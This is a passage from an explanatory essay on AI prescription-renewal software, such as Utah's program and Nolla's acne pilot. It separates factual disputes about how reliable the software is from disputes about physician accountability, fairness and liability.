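Several of these disputes are about facts. Utah's medical board expects doctors handling refills to notice problems that software would miss, while the state thinks safeguards and a restricted drug list can make the software safe enough. Independent reviewers with access to patients' full records could test this by comparing the AI's decisions with those of patients' regular doctors. Price disagrees with van de Sande's group partly about how reliable clinicians become with enough training and time.

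Other disputes would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Suppose a trial found that AI renewals caused the same amount of harm with or without a doctor's approval. A patient might still reasonably want a doctor to answer for the decision, and the American College of Physicians asks for physician accountability as well as review. Someone else might prefer a company with good insurance, a lower price and no wait. Under Nolla's pilot, each acne prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it, and whether that clinician should answer for a mistake is a question of fairness.

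Disputes over liability are about both fairness and consequences. Toro-Tobon and colleagues consider it unfair to blame doctors for errors they can't reasonably detect, and better data on missed errors wouldn't refute that. But liability also affects what developers do. If they had to pay for errors that reviewers miss, they might improve their software, withdraw useful tools or raise their prices, and legislators would need evidence from real hospitals and companies to know which.
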